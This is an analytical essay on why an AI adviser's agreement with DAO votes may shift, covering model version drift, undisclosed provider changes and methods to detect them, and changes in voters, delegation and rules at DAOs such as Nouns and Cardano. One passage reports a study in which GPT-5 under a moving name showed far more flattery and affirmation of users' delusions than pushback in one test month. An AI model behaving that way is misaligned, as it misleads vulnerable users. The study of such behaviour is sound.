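Decisions about shared money often involve values, for instance when a DAO must choose between the interests of its largest holders and those of its newest users. Research on how models' values change between versions is less developed than research on their accuracy. M. Z. Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications* (2026) tracked moral values across released versions of 14 models. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) points out that neither Naser's study nor the others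 he reviews of deployed models state how small a change their methods could detect. When such a study finds that values were stable, it is therefore difficult to tell whether they were or whether the test was too coarse to detect a change.

Other studies of models' moral values have had mixed findings. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used a moral psychology questionnaire on how much weight people give to concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. Models differed from one another and from a representative human sample, and the differences grew as models became more capable. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six platforms with short moral stories and found mostly stable profiles, both within and across models. The two studies used different tasks, and a model's answers to a questionnaire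 may not predict its verdict on a particular case.

Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026), in *Changing Tunes*, put 200 questions on 12 political topics to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers generally stayed neutral but drifted slightly to the right, and the shifts often coincided with new releases. The models also hedged more over time. *“Turning right”?* (2025) also reports a rightward shift across ChatGPT versions, based on more than 3,000 runs of a political questionnaire, although every version stayed in the libertarian left quadrant.

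It's unclear how a drift to the right would affect a vote on lending parameters, but an adviser that hedges more will recommend fewer clear approvals. A rule that treats "uncertain" as "no" would then produce more rejections. GPT-5's low approval counts at PowerDAO would fit this pattern. But newer versions aren't always more cautious. GPT-3.5 answered more sensitive questions in June 2023 than in March, while GPT-4 answered fewer.

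*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) is the closest parallel to advice on proposals. Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations from three companies to rate 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. He found considerable stability. Different configurations asked on the same day gave opposite signs to the same action in only 4.3% of cases, and all five ranked the last four administrations in the same order.

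Switching models also changed the ratings more than waiting 25 days did. For the four configurations from Google and Anthropic, a configuration's ratings of the same action 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points. Same-day ratings from two different models differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, while those from two settings of the same Claude model differed by 0.38. These figures cover one month and well-known policies, about which the models had probably read similar things. Models may disagree more about an obscure grant request.

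The fifth configuration, from the French company Mistral, changed more because the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new system halfway through the month. Its ratings of the presidential actions moved closer to zero, from an average distance of 3.20 points to 2.50, and its average stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. The new system was also more consistent between runs, and its ratings were closer to those of the other chatbots. It is unclear whether this is an improvement, because there are no correct ratings to compare against and chatbots that agree can share the same errors.

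How much such a change matters depends on how a DAO uses the ratings. If it funds every proposal rated 3 or higher, milder ratings mean fewer grants, even if the model still prefers the same proposals. If it funds the five highest-rated proposals, milder ratings have no effect as long as the order stays the same. Vasilyev's results give some reason to expect a broad ordering to be more stable than the results of a cut-off. However, his shared ranking is of four administrations, each an average over 9 to 12 actions, so the order of two similar proposals could still flip.

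### How soon a tested version has a successor

New model versions arrive quickly compared with the pace of DAO votes. In the four model lines that Fan and colleagues studied, the gap between generations ranged from zero to nine months and averaged about four. The prospective test of 102 decisions would take PowerDAO more than twenty months, or about five generations at that average.

The gap can be much shorter for commercial models. Vasilyev began rating policies with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 13 September 2026. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Sonnet 5.5 appeared in the chat interface on 28 September, so both Claude models in the study had successors by its sixteenth day. Anthropic's published instructions for Opus 5 date from 24 July, two months before its successor.

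After a new release, a DAO can keep using the version it tested until the provider retires it. Vasilyev similarly kept using Opus 5 for the rest of the month.

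## Do models change without notice under the same name?

A DAO that keeps using the version it tested relies on the provider to keep serving the same model in the same way. Providers sometimes change the model or how they serve it without telling users. Outsiders have detected such changes most often at companies that host other developers' models, and have also found several in consumer chat interfaces. They have found far fewer where a developer serves its own models to other companies' software, although faults occur there too.

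### What can change behind a name

The most obvious cause of such changes is new weights. A provider can train a model further or reassign its name to a successor, as Google did with gemini-3.5-flash.

A provider can also change the system prompt, the hidden instructions it places before the user's text, without changing the model's weights. Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, answered under an altered system prompt in three incidents in 2025. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

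Compression is harder to notice. A provider can run a model on less hardware by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantization), usually with some loss of quality. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that providers have a financial reason to do this without disclosing it, because large models are expensive to run and customers want fast replies.

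The other causes are in the infrastructure that runs the model. A large provider runs each model on many servers, often with several types of chip, and a fault in one place can degrade the responses to some requests but not others. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults in detail.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model take in much longer text. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got a series of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

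Two more bugs followed in late August. A misconfiguration on one type of chip occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer to an English question could contain Thai or Chinese characters. The last bug surfaced when Anthropic, fixing an earlier problem, rewrote the code that picks each token. The new version exposed a flaw in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

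Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Its own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. On 9 September, *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quoted the company's notice that it had fixed a bug dating from 5 August. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders cannot directly verify this.

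Anthropic traces all three problems to its infrastructure, so a fixed model name would not have protected against them. Repeating an old test might not have helped either. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, a rerun of PowerDAO's 102 proposals has a 44% chance of containing no misrouted requests.

### Tracking a service through one token

An outsider could look for changes by sending a service the same test questions several times a day, but the cost adds up. Chauvin and colleagues mention a project that tested five models four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

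Their own method, log-probability tracking, uses numbers that some APIs (the interfaces through which other companies' software sends requests) return along with the text. For each token of the reply, these APIs give the logarithms of the 5 to 20 highest probabilities that the model calculated. Even a one-token reply therefore comes with several precise numbers, which can reveal a shift too small to change the token itself.

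The numbers vary a little between identical requests even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages:

1. Send the prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the top-ranked tokens. Do this N times.
2. Do the same N times at a later date.
3. For every token that appears in any of the replies, calculate its mean log probability in each period. If a reply doesn't list the token, use the lowest value in that reply, since the token's true value can't be higher.
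4. Take the absolute difference between the two means for each token, and average these differences over all n tokens:

S = (1/n) Σ | mean₁(i) − mean₂(i) |

5. Pool the 2N replies, split them at random into two groups of N, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one.

Suppose three tokens appear. Their means are −0.40, −1.60 and −2.80 in the first period and −0.55, −1.45 and −2.50 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.30, so their average, S, is 0.20. If 2 in 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.20 or more, the p-value is 0.002, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

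The letter "x" works as a test prompt, even though it has nothing to do with grant requests, because fine-tuning or compressing a model usually alters all of its weights, which shifts its reply to almost any prompt at least slightly. Chauvin and colleagues checked this on five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They made 58 altered copies of each by training it a little further, deleting weights or adding random noise, then compared their method with two others. The accuracy figure in the table is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cost is for hourly sampling at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

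| Method | What it sends | Accuracy (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts with 50-token answers | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate overall than the algebra test, but its cost is more than 2,000 times lower. It did clearly better on very small changes, reliably detecting the deletion of one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra test needed one in 16 and model equality testing needed half. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computing power and changes the weights much less than ordinary training does.

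### Thirty-seven suspected changes

At that price, Chauvin and colleagues could monitor 189 endpoints (each a single model offered by a single provider) every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each endpoint's latest 24 replies with the previous 24. They raised an alarm only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. This is a demanding rule, because an S of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the top tokens have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

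It produced 37 alarms on 29 endpoints. The endpoints were observed for a combined 42.8 years, which gives 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 a year, followed by Lambda at 1.9. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no alarms.

Of the 37 alarms, 34 concerned open-weight models, which Chauvin and colleagues find notable because users might expect such models to be more stable. But most of the endpoints they monitored served open-weight models, so a large majority of the alarms would have fallen there anyway. Alarm rates differed more by type of provider. OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, which serve models they developed themselves, had one alarm in 9.8 years of observation. The seven companies that mainly host other developers' models had 36 in 33 years, about ten times the rate. One of those 36 was for GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure, while the team found no change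 over the same months in a dated version of GPT-4o that OpenAI served itself.

Nobody has confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. When the team asked about some earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks did not answer, while Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm was probably trivial. On an endpoint at the provider Chutes, the printed tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, which suggests a cosmetic change in how the service turns tokens into text. Two other alarms were duplicates because they appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model.

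The count could also be too low. The rule ignores small shifts, and it would probably miss intermittent faults. If a fault affected requests as rarely as Anthropic's first bug initially did, only 18% of 24-request sets would include an affected request, and a single odd reply would barely move the average. The method also depends on providers' cooperation. Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting one-token requests for its GPT-4.1 models through that gateway, though not through its own API.

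### Prompts on the border between two answers

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get nearly the same sensitivity from the output text alone. They look for "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are about equally likely to come first in the model's response.

The reason near-ties are so sensitive has to do with temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Let d be the first token's lead over the second in the model's raw scores, and T the temperature. If no other token comes close, the service picks the first with probability

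p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

At a temperature of 1, a small change in the model that moves d from 0 to 0.01 raises p from 50% to 50.25%. Detecting that difference would take hundreds of thousands of requests. At a temperature of 0.001, the same change raises p from 50% to 99.995%, and a few requests are enough. If the first token already has a lead of 1, p is practically 100% both before and after, and the prompt cannot be used to detect the change. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero when one token leads but grows without limit when two or more tie, for almost any direction in which the weights might move.

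Ties occur fairly often in practice, though exact ones should be very rare in theory. Computers round the scores, and variation between runs can tip a near-tie either way. The team finds ties by sending many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that receive more than one answer. It then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. A later check samples each prompt only three times and compares how often each answer appears with the reference. On altered copies of nine open models, this method reached an accuracy of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. The best rival that also uses only text output scored 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

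The team then searched 131 commercial endpoints from 34 providers and found border inputs on 73% of them after 1,000 prompts, and on up to 78% after a longer search. Different models rarely share border inputs, so anyone who monitors a new model has to search again.

The team monitored an earlier and smaller set of 53 endpoints live, once a day for 23 days. They counted a change when the average difference from the reference stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. If an endpoint that had split evenly between two answers starts giving only one of them, the difference is exactly 0.5.

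Eight endpoints met this condition. One of these alarms has a public explanation, while none of the 37 earlier ones does. According to its changelog, the host Together AI redirected a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion on 29 January 2026. Two other alarms, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, concerned a DeepSeek model that Together AI had redirected to a successor six days earlier, so those hosts may have made a similar swap. Eight alarms in 23 days correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the rate from log-probability tracking, but it is based on few cases, and the two rates come from different endpoints and alarm rules.

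Both methods compare a service with its own past, so neither can detect a host that has served a compressed copy from the first day. For open-weight models, an auditor can check for this by comparing the host's answers with those from a copy of the published weights. Zhu and colleagues send each prompt to the host once and to their own copy many times, use the copy to score how predictable each answer's words are, and note where the host's answer ranks among the rest. Over many prompts, the ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest if the two models are the same and bunch up if they differ. The test works with ordinary questions, so a dishonest host can't easily recognize it and answer with the genuine model.

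### Five chatbots over thirty days

A change in one token's probability doesn't mean the advice has changed. Vasilyev recorded judgments directly, through consumer chat interfaces, where users can't control the exact version, system prompt or routing. His five configurations were Mistral's chatbot Vibe in its "Think" mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Besides the 40 presidential actions, they rated 15 hypothetical government reforms from 1 to 5 by the size of their benefit. Over the 30 days to 12 October 2026, they made 16,500 judgments, each with a stated confidence and a short comment.

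The chatbots' ratings usually changed very little over time. Two runs of the same chatbot on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action on the −5 to +5 scale. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions every day. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral, so waiting changed the ratings less than switching models did.

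Vasilyev also found three episodes in which a service's judgments changed for days or permanently. In the table, the size of an action rating is its average distance from zero.

| Service and measure | Usual | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, length of comments on actions | 31 characters | 90 characters |
| Mistral, reform rating | 3.80 | 3.16 |
| Sonnet 5, length of comments | 71 characters | 83 characters |
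| Sonnet 5, reform rating | 3.67 | 3.41 |
| Sonnet 5, actions rated zero | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Opus 5 (high effort), size of action rating | 2.80 | 2.04 |
| Opus 5 (high effort), actions rated zero | 0.3% | 8.0% |
| Opus 5 (max effort), size of action rating | 2.89 | 1.97 |
| Opus 5 (max effort), actions rated zero | 2.5% | 14.3% |
| Opus 5 (max effort), reform rating | 3.85 | 3.08 |

Mistral's move to a new system caused the largest change, which was also the easiest to explain. On 27 September, its private mode was renamed, and a day later the separate "Think" option disappeared. Mistral's release notes had announced that accounts would move in phases from 14 September, so the change was not strictly without notice. But a user would have had to read the notes to connect the renamed option with milder ratings, and Mistral does not state which model it now uses. For five of the eight measures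 that Vasilyev compared, every daily value after the switch fell outside the range of the daily values before it.

Sonnet 5 changed temporarily in September. Vasilyev asked the Claude models each day for their knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days between 18 and 24 September it answered August 2026, wrote longer comments and rated the reforms lower. On 22 September it answered January again, and its comments and its ratings of how contested the reforms were returned to their usual levels. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence of its identity, but here the answer changed together with the judgments, which suggests that Anthropic served a different model or configuration under the same name. It was not the newly released Sonnet 5.5, which gave June 2026 as its cutoff.

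On five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, Opus 5 gave much more neutral ratings at both effort settings, while its stated cutoff and the length of its comments stayed the same. Because both settings changed together, the cause was probably something they share. The episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month, and Vasilyev does not know what caused the shift.

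The statistical case is weaker for Opus than for Sonnet. Vasilyev picked out the five days because their ratings looked odd, which exaggerates the contrast in the table. He therefore also compared all nine days before Opus 5.5 was released with all the days from the release onwards, a split that doesn't depend on the ratings. In that comparison, 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly at the 5% level.

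These episodes can make even a recent one-time evaluation misleading, because an evaluator can finish a backtest in a single day and that day may be unusual. Someone who tested Opus 5 through the chat interface on a random day that month had a one in six chance of getting an unusually neutral day. For Sonnet 5, the chance of an unusual day was at least one in five. At the max effort setting, Opus 5 found no material effect in one in seven actions on its unusual days, compared with one in 40 on the other days before the release. A DAO that counts neutral ratings as rejections could have recorded an agreement rate on one of those days that did not hold the following week.

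### One moving name, tested twice

Users of a moving name can expect the model behind it to change, but they can't tell from the name how large the changes will be. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured one case. In early October 2025, they tested gpt-5-chat-latest, the name under which OpenAI offered developers the model behind ChatGPT, in 20-turn conversations. A second model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories or delusions. GPT-5 graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help.

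Kirgis and colleagues compared the October grades with those from a mid-August test that used the same 14 opening prompts. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. Results for chatgpt-4o-latest, an older model tested both times, hardly changed, which makes it less likely that a difference in the test procedure caused the reversal.

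Fourteen prompts is a small sample, and conversations about delusions are very different from funding decisions. Still, an adviser that used the model under this name might have encouraged a member with a bad idea in August and objected to the same idea in October.

### How far to trust a dated version

The best evidence that dated versions stay the same comes from the 19 OpenAI endpoints, which included dated names such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Chauvin and colleagues observed them for a combined 6.9 years and saw no alarms. They should have seen seven or eight if these endpoints had changed as often as models at the hosting companies. That much observation still can't rule out a true rate as high as about 0.4 changes a year per endpoint. The result also covers only changes large enough to trigger the alarm, in models for which OpenAI releases log probabilities.

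*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on the other side. The researchers sent more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. For OpenAI and Google, they used model names that the company can point to newer versions, but for Anthropic's Claude they used dated versions. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured its distance from the average answer to the same question. A lasting jump in that distance suggests a change in the service.

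They found jumps on three dates. The jump on 2 October appeared only in GPT-4o, just after OpenAI moved that name from its May version to its August version. The jumps on 3 and 24 September have no known cause. The 3 September jump affected several Claude models and several OpenAI models, so at face value some dated versions changed too.

The team may have caused the jump on 3 September by editing its own software in a way that affected other models' answers. Two competing companies are unlikely to change several models on the same day, and the study switched to a different Perplexity model that day. The effect was small in any case. Asked for the vote shares of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump by gender, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to make a prediction both before and after the jump. The main change was that it began to open its refusal with an apology.

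The evidence therefore favours using a dated version from the model's own developer over a third-party host or a name whose underlying model can change. The main remaining risk is infrastructure faults like Anthropic's. But a dated version protects only software that requests it by name. DAO members who paste a proposal into a chatbot use a different service, even when the provider presents the two as the same model. Kirgis and colleagues ran the same conversations with GPT-4o through OpenAI's API and through ChatGPT. The API version showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, while the ChatGPT version referred users to outside help 40 times as often. A backtest through the API may therefore be a poor guide to the advice those members receive.

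## How do communities change while the model stays the same?

A DAO's agreement rate can shift even when the DAO uses a dated version of the model from its developer, because members, delegates, proposals and rules all change.

Suppose a change in the community reverses n out of N yes-or-no decisions while the AI's recommendations stay the same. Each reversal turns a match into a miss or a miss into a match. If the AI used to match a share h of the reversed decisions, the agreement rate changes by

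ΔA = (n / N) × (1 − 2h)

When voters reverse some decisions, the AI's match rate falls if it had matched more than half of them and rises if it had matched fewer. Suppose stricter voters at PowerDAO had rejected 10 of the 70 proposals it accepted, picked without regard to what the models recommended. GPT-4-mini approved 80% of the accepted proposals, so it would lose about eight matches and gain two, and its total matches would fall from 68 to 62. GPT-5 approved only 34% of them, so its total would rise from 53 to about 56. Stricter voters would therefore affect the two scores in the same way as an influx of weak proposals.

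### Who votes

New voters affect the agreement rate only if they vote differently from existing voters and hold enough voting power to change results. Turnout can rise a lot without this happening. Okutan and colleagues tracked participation, meaning the share of all voting power that took part, in the 14 DAOs on the Internet Computer over the 20 months to September 2024. They report that participation ended higher than at launch in every DAO, while approval rates hardly changed. In OpenChat, which runs a messaging service, participation rose from 52.4% in January 2024 to 71.4% in September.

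A likely reason is that the yes votes alone can exceed half of all voting power. If 52.4% of the voting power takes part and 96.8% of that is in favour (the average across the 14 DAOs), the yes votes make up 50.7% of the total, so the proposal would pass even if everyone who stayed away voted no.

Turnout has fallen on other platforms. Okutan and colleagues cite research that found a drastic decline at Yearn Finance, an investment DAO on the Ethereum blockchain, and higher engagement with early proposals than with later ones at Uniswap and Compound. They attribute the difference between these platforms and the Internet Computer mainly to cost and convenience. A vote on Compound cost $7.88 on average, whereas voting on the Internet Computer is free and most of its DAOs pay members to vote. Members can also set their accounts to follow others. An account then votes automatically whenever a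 majority of the accounts it follows agree, so participation can rise without more people reading the proposals.

The contrast may also be smaller than it looks, because Okutan and colleagues measured voting power, while some of the studies they cite counted token holders, most of whom own very little. None of the 14 DAOs was older than 20 months, so a decline could still come. One of the three researchers works at DFINITY, which develops the Internet Computer.

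Where results are closer, higher turnout could move the agreement rate in either direction. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) shows that additional voters can make a correct decision more or less likely. In the simplest case, if three independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time, less often than a single voter. As turnout rose, an AI that gives good advice would agree with the DAO more often in the first case and less often in the second.

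### Who holds the votes

In most large DAOs, a few holders matter much more than general turnout. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 Ethereum DAOs with large treasuries, using blockchain data from 1 September 2025. In 39 of them, the top ten token holders had more than half of the voting power. Thousands of small voters could join or leave such a DAO without changing a result, but one large holder could reverse many results by changing its policy.

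Sometimes that holder is another organization. Balancer, an exchange, gives the most voting power to members who lock up their tokens for a year. Many members instead give their tokens to a service that locks them and issues a tradable substitute, but the service then gets the votes. Pahari and colleagues found that one such service, Aura, controlled 65% of the voting power at Balancer, and another, Convex, 53% at Curve.

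This makes the 92.5% agreement rate that Capponi and colleagues reported harder to interpret, because half of their proposals came from Balancer and Aura Finance. Those two DAOs are not independent. A change in how Aura votes could affect results in both, so errors on their proposals may add up instead of averaging out. Pahari and colleagues measured concentration on a single date, so their data can't show whether it is rising.

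Delegation can make a community look more stable than it is. In *Cardano's Voltaire Governance*, Talmon and Elem (2026) studied Cardano, a blockchain on which holders of the ADA token assign their votes to registered representatives. Of 220,784 holders who did so between September 2024 and August 2025, 94.3% never switched representative, although switching is free. Talmon and Elem see this as evidence of inertia because holders often stayed even after their representative became inactive, though some holders had joined late in the period and had little time to switch.

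Votes can still change despite that inertia. In March 2026, the ten largest representatives held 48.7% of the active voting power on Cardano. If one of them changes its mind about treasury spending, all the votes assigned to it change too, even though no holder has done anything. The agreement rate would then change in one step, by the amount given by the formula above, without any visible change in membership.

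Data on turnover elsewhere is poor. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, counted 56,695 changes of delegate at Uniswap and 119,781 at ENS, which manages names for blockchain addresses, from each one's launch to June 2025. These totals include holders' first choices of delegate as well as later switches, so they can't be used to calculate a turnover rate. Messias and Ide also compared token holders' posts in DAO forums with their delegates' records and found that the two often didn't match. Switching delegates can therefore change how a holder's tokens are used in votes even if the holder's views stay the same.

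Voting power may also concentrate among delegates who are already successful. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) followed 84 delegate wallets day by day. The median number of votes a wallet held from others on a given day was zero, but the average was about 1.4 million and the maximum 15.8 million. Messias and Ide cite research on Uniswap in which delegates with successful past proposals attracted more votes. If this continues, results should become easier to predict, and the agreement rate of an AI that has matched those delegates in the past would rise. The rate would fall again if one of them left.

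### What reaches a vote, and under which rules

A different mix of proposals can change the agreement rate even if everyone's judgment stays the same, as the reweighted DAO-AI figures showed. The mix can change because DAOs add new types of proposals. By September 2024, OpenChat had created 41 proposal types and ICLighthouse, a seven-month-old finance DAO, had created 97, compared with a median of 3 across the 14 DAOs that Okutan and colleagues studied. An old backtest can't measure how well an AI handles types created after the test. Meneguzzo, Schifanella and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics*, also found a high concentration of proposers across 50 DAOs, so the mix could change when one prolific member joins or leaves.

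A change in a DAO's rules can reverse a result even if every vote stays the same. Suppose 5 million tokens take part in a vote, with 4.5 million in favour. The proposal passes if the quorum is 4 million. If the DAO raises the quorum to 6 million, the same votes lead to a rejection, and an AI that recommended "yes" no longer matches the result. Raising quorums or approval thresholds therefore lowers the agreement rate of an AI that tends to recommend "yes", just as stricter voters would.

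Many of Cardano's rules changed in a short time. Three founding organizations effectively controlled its governance until September 2024, when an interim constitution came into force. A permanent one replaced it on 23 February 2025. According to Talmon and Elem, a treasury payment must now be approved by at least 67% of the representatives' active voting power and more than 67% of a constitutional committee. The community also sets a cap on total withdrawals, which was 350 million ADA for 2025. Before voting begins, the software rejects any request that would exceed the cap.

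Under that cap, the same request could be valid early in the year and invalid a few months later, once other projects have used up the money. An AI that judges only the merits would recommend it both times. A backtest on past votes would not reveal this, because it excludes requests that never reached a vote.

An unchanged rule can become easier or harder to satisfy. Cardano applies its 67% threshold to voting power that holders have actively delegated, which was about 15.7% of all ADA in March 2026, so a proposal needed support from about 10.5% of the total supply. If active delegation doubled, the same threshold would require about 21%.

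### The split at Nouns DAO

Nouns DAO's voters and budget changed at the same time when it split in September 2023. The DAO auctions one digital collectible, called a Noun, every day and puts the proceeds into a shared treasury. Each Noun carries one vote. Members have funded projects ranging from financial investments to a global pizza party that cost about $42,000. Disagreement over such spending appears to have contributed to the split, in which the owners of 472 Nouns left with a proportional share of the treasury. Roughly 800 Nouns existed by then, based on one a day since August 2021, so the departing owners probably held more than half of the potential votes.

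Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan (2026), in *Mapping Partisan Fault Lines Within DAOs*, analysed all 330 proposals that went to a vote before the split. For each proposal, they measured how often each pair of voters active in the last ten votes had disagreed. They then grouped voters with similar records and checked which groups the future leavers were in. Over the final 44 proposals, 90% of the leavers were in the same group, compared with 47% when the votes were shuffled at random. The leavers include people who left in two later splits, so some of them remained after September 2023.

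The leavers also became much more active. On average, fewer than two of their addresses voted on each of the first 256 proposals, about 6% of all voters. From 22 March 2023 until the split, the average was more than eight, or 17%.

Recounting old votes without the members who have since left shows how the remaining members voted. Suppose a grant request failed by 130 votes to 170, and the leavers had cast 10 of the yes votes and 80 of the no votes. Without them, it passes by 120 to 90. A recount reverses the result whenever the leavers' net votes for the winning side exceeded its margin. Almost any recount would leave a near-unanimous result unchanged, but Nouns had fewer of these than most DAOs in the study. At least a fifth of voters opposed the result on more than 30% of Nouns proposals, but almost never at Lido, another DAO in the study.

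The recount also casts doubt on a common remedy for outdated data, which is to give recent cases more weight. At Nouns, the members who left in the split took part most in the last votes before it, so those votes may be a worse guide to the remaining community than older ones. This is inferred from the number of addresses rather than the number of Nouns, and one address can hold many Nouns.

A recount can't capture how the split changed the views of those who stayed. If those who left had mostly opposed spending, grants should have become easier to pass. But the treasury had also shrunk, so the same request took up a larger share of it, which could have made the remaining members stricter. The analysis by Lloyd and colleagues ends at the split, so it can't show which effect was stronger. There is plenty of later data, since Nouns had created 794 proposals by June 2025 according to Messias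 and Ide, more than half of them after the split.

No study appears to have measured an AI adviser's agreement rate before and after this kind of split or rule change, so the likely size of the effect has to be calculated.

### How a frozen model ages

Members who stay can also change their standards, and DAOs rarely record when this happens. The monthly approval rates that Okutan and colleagues report combine all types of proposal, so the rate could stay steady even if voters became stricter about grants while upgrades became more common. Medical societies, by contrast, publish dated guidelines, so evaluators can test a model on judgments known to have changed.

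*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* tested OpenAI and Meta models on recommendations that changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline. The test had 363 automatically generated multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose training data ended before the newer version came out, did significantly worse than models with later data. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B all scored over 90%.

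The study attributes the gap to the age of the training data, not model size. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored similarly, which gives this some support, because a large gain from general ability should also have separated those two. But there is little room for improvement above 90%, and the models with newer data were also from later generations. The questions cover only recommendations that changed. Questions on unchanged recommendations would have helped test this explanation, because older models should do about as well as newer ones on them if outdated knowledge is their only weakness.

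A frozen model keeps the same knowledge and capabilities, but its answers can become wrong as circumstances change. GPT-3.5-Turbo would give much the same answers about COVID-19 treatment the day before a new guideline as the day after, but the guideline would make some of them wrong. An AI adviser with fixed weights becomes outdated in the same way when the DAO it advises adopts a new constitution or loses half its voters.

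It can also become outdated because the proposals themselves become unfamiliar. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models predicted new text by adding up how improbable each model found the successive tokens and dividing by the length of the text. It compared results for text from the six months before a model's release with results 3, 6, 9 and 12 months after it. Predictions of BBC news generally got worse over time, while predictions of Wikipedia articles stayed about the same, probably because about 92% of the sampled BBC texts were about recent events and 98% of the Wikipedia texts were about history.

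A DAO that mostly adjusts lending limits may therefore get more lasting use from a model than a DAO that keeps launching products. The same study found that newer and more powerful models lost accuracy faster when they had to predict future events. But the models it tested are now old, and a stronger model that starts out more accurate can still be more accurate after a faster decline.

### What current documents can repair

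The usual remedy for outdated knowledge is retrieval, in which software finds current documents and adds them to the model's input. This can supply missing facts. If a model advising on Cardano receives the current constitution, the withdrawal cap and the amount already spent, it has the information it needs to reject a request that would exceed the cap, even if its training ended before the cap existed. Ordinary code could do this check more reliably, since it only requires adding the request to the amount already spent and comparing the total with the cap.

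A model given the right document may still not follow it. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), a study of outdated medical knowledge, cites earlier research in which models rejected current information and relied on what they had memorized. Wu, Xu and colleagues, in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025), tested seven models on 4,290 scenarios that simulated changes in medical guidelines, and the models had difficulty rejecting outdated recommendations. A DAO could test for this by giving its adviser the new rules and a proposal that they forbid but the old rules allowed.

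Retrieval can even add outdated guidance. DAO-AI, for example, looks up similar past proposals. At Nouns in late 2023, such a search would have returned votes that included members who had since left, and the model would have had no basis for discounting those votes unless the software had marked or recounted them.

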